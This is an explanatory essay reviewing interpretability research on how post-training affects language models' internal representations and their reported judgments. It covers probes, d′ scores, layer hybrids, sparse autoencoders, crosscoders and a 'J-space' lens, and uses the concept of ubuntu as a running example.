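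Many models gave the same answer to nearly every text, so Laubrock instead measured how much more probability they gave to the answer "AI" than to "human". If A is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score on this measure than a random human text, then

d′ = √2 × z(A)

where z converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to ranking 76% of pairs correctly. A general habit of answering "human" doesn't affect d′, because it lowers every text's score equally. A negative d′ means that the model tends to rank texts the wrong way round.

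Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ ranging from 1.35 for chat messages to 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance or below it. For example, the post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, so it ranked about 24% of pairs correctly.

Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average, enough to drop a model from chance to about 40%. d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, though the size of the drop depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. Where developers had released intermediate versions, the drop happened mostly during SFT.

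Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, in which the models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but some base models' answers did not. The table converts Laubrock's d′ values into the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
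|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 27% | over 99% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% | 99% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 71% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | over 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | over 99% | over 99% |
| OLMo 3 7B | over 99% | over 99% |

The Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their results are less reliable. The other results show that post-training can also help a model use something it already represents.

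Laubrock trained another probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones, where it ranked true statements below false ones. The probe had apparently learned whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the negation. The Apertus and OLMo 2 base models may have answered wrongly because they relied on the same information, although Laubrock didn't check this statement by statement.

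This kind of misreading is a form of failed readout, but its results differ from those of guessing. An assistant that judges by warmth may pick the wrong reply nearly every time when the ubuntu reply is the plainer of the two, even if its activations separate replies that express ubuntu from those that don't. A recognition score below chance, like the one Dierking and colleagues found after one-sided training, is therefore not evidence that the model has lost the concept.

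Labelled examples in the prompt can partly correct a misreading. With 16 examples, the models judged authorship better in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. But the post-trained model remained worse than its base model in all five direct comparisons.

### How training data can teach a misleading cue

Laubrock tested whether training data determine how a model uses what it represents by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. One version of the training data also included 1,994 correctly labelled judgments about whether people or AI wrote news articles. Another gave these articles random labels.

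With correct labels, the model's d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper articles and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with roughly zero for random labels. But d′ fell to −0.58 on chat messages, so the model ranked only about 34% of pairs correctly. A probe could still identify the AI-written chats about as well as before.

The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to classify chats by cues that work for news. A probe for AI-written news, trained on the base model, also ranked the chats the wrong way round. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers to individual chats. Classifiers that counted words or short strings of letters predicted those answers less well, so the fine-tuned model seems to have relied on something the base model already represented about news.

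The same could happen if a developer tried to restore ubuntu using only examples about funerals. The assistant might learn to associate the concept with mourning and ritual, and fail to recognize it in a quarrel about money. Recognition would improve for funerals and worsen elsewhere, while the underlying representation stayed the same.

Laubrock also searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and a sample of Apertus's. Both contained many requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. This fits the idea that post-training improves the judgments it trains and may damage others. The evidence is limited, because training on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce the damage from OLMo 2's official fine-tuning. If the idea is right, ubuntu is at risk because post-training data probably rarely require a model to distinguish it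 from ordinary family advice.

### Changes in the early layers

Laubrock built hybrids that took their lower layers from one version of a model and their upper layers from another. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, d′ on textbook summaries fell only when the first 8 layers came from the version after SFT, although we might expect a problem with readout to come from the last few layers. The base model had a d′ of 0.43, and the SFT version had −0.04. Combining the SFT version's first 8 layers with the base model's remaining 24 gave −0.50, and the reverse hybrid gave 0.59.

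Changes in the early layers were therefore enough to produce the damage, and OLMo 2 showed a similar pattern. But the first hybrid did worse than both of its source models, so some of the effect may come from combining them. The improvement on the negated statements involved layers 9 to 16.

Laubrock then copied activations between versions at selected points in the prompt. From about the middle of the network on, copying the activations for the text hardly changed judgments of authorship. Copying those for the question and answer cue after the text transferred much or all of the effect of SFT. This suggests that SFT changed how the model used the text when answering more than how it represented the text.

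In the lower half of Apertus, though, the activations for the text carried part of the damage. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations for a negated statement at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so SFT had changed how the model represented the statement as well as how it answered. The superficial alignment hypothesis fits much of this evidence, but post-training can clearly change more than a model's final choice of words.

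Changing only the last step of an assistant's computation might not correct a misreading of ubuntu, because the earlier layers may already have passed the wrong information to the position where the answer begins.

### Features shared by base and chat models

SAEs allow a broader comparison because they cover many features at once. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models. They then replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with a reconstruction from the base model's SAE and measured how well the chat model still predicted text.

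In Mistral 7B, the base model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) worked almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE. The result was similar for a small Qwen model, but not for an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose weights had changed unusually much in post-training. The researchers had to exclude some extremely large activations, fewer than 1% of the total. These results suggest that base and chat models often have very similar representations, at least in the middle layer.

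Tests of whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer between base and chat models provide almost no evidence about individual rare concepts. If post-training had deleted a feature for ubuntu, the base model's SAE would still contain an entry for it. That entry would never activate in the chat model, and the SAE would reconstruct the chat model's activations just as well. Using the chat model's SAE on the base model could in principle reveal the loss, but Kissane and colleagues tested the SAEs mainly on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of general text, in which ubuntu might never appear.

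*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared individual features in a base model and its chat version using a crosscoder, which is like an SAE trained on both models together. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If the base model direction has zero length, the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

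Many of these apparently new features turned out to exist in both models. Standard crosscoder training penalises long directions, so it may shrink the base model's direction for a feature to zero if the base model uses that feature only weakly. The base model may also represent the same information through a combination of other features. Minder and colleagues used a training method that avoids most of these errors and still found some features specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, including ones for refusals, false information and personal questions.

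To find a deleted concept, researchers would need features that exist only in the base model, but Minder and colleagues concentrated on those specific to the chat model. The same errors could probably occur in reverse, so a crosscoder might make ubuntu look deleted when post-training had only weakened it. The concept also needs its own feature. An SAE or crosscoder keeps the features most useful for reconstructing its training text, so a concept that hardly ever appears there may not get one.

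### Concepts a model is ready to express

A concept may affect some of a model's processing even if the model can't mention it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) addresses this distinction. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning, while the rest remains automatic.

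Researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens to find a language model's equivalent of a global workspace. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the tool measures the average effect of activations on later outputs across many contexts. The researchers use this to identify the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, which they call the J-space.

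In an example from Anthropic's research on its model Claude, once "France" is in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally and used correct grammar, but it lost abilities that are more demanding.

This offers a possible test for default suppression. If a probe showed that both the base model and the assistant represent ubuntu when given the sister's question, but the concept entered only the base model's J-space, then post-training would have left the concept in place and made the model less likely to mention it. Laubrock notes that post-training shapes what the J-space contains, so the idea is plausible. However, the test would need a word or phrase for ubuntu that the lens could detect.

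### What a probe for ubuntu would have to show

A probe may succeed by detecting information already in the prompt. In Laubrock's study, a classifier that only counted words had a d′ of 1.73 on chat messages, compared with a median of 1.35 for the probes. A probe for ubuntu could likewise be detecting mentions of kin and reconciliation.

To reduce the chance that a probe detects only words associated with ubuntu, researchers could write pairs of replies that give the same advice in almost the same words, but with ubuntu's reason for it in only one. If the probe tells the replies apart no better than a word count does, its success is weak evidence that the model represents the concept. Researchers should also try the probe on a comparable model trained without any documents about ubuntu.

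Even a well-controlled probe of this kind tests how a model represents a reply that someone else has written. When the model answers the sister by default, it starts with only her question, which doesn't mention ubuntu. Researchers could therefore train the probe on replies and then apply it to questions alone. If the base model's activations move further in the ubuntu direction for a question about estranged siblings than for one about an unpaid bank loan, the model has connected the concept with the kind of situation it applies to. If the assistant's activations don't show this difference, post-training has probably weakened the connection, although the assistant may still recognise the concept in a finished reply.

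Researchers should try the same probe on both versions of the model. Laubrock found that probes trained on one version usually worked on the other when they used activations from the text itself, but much less well when they used activations from the position where the answer begins. So if an ubuntu probe trained on the base model failed on the assistant, post-training might have rearranged the information rather than removed it. Training a new probe on the assistant would help distinguish these cases. If the new probe also failed, while word counts and other probes still worked, the case for loss would be stronger, though a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

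Activation steering could then show whether the assistant can use what the probe detects. If it can, adding the ubuntu direction should change the reasons it gives the sister and what it says she and her brother owe each other. If steering only adds the words "community" and "togetherness" to the usual advice about boundaries, the direction probably represents the vocabulary of ubuntu more than the concept. An unchanged answer wouldn't prove that the concept was missing, because the researchers might have steered at the wrong layer or too weakly.
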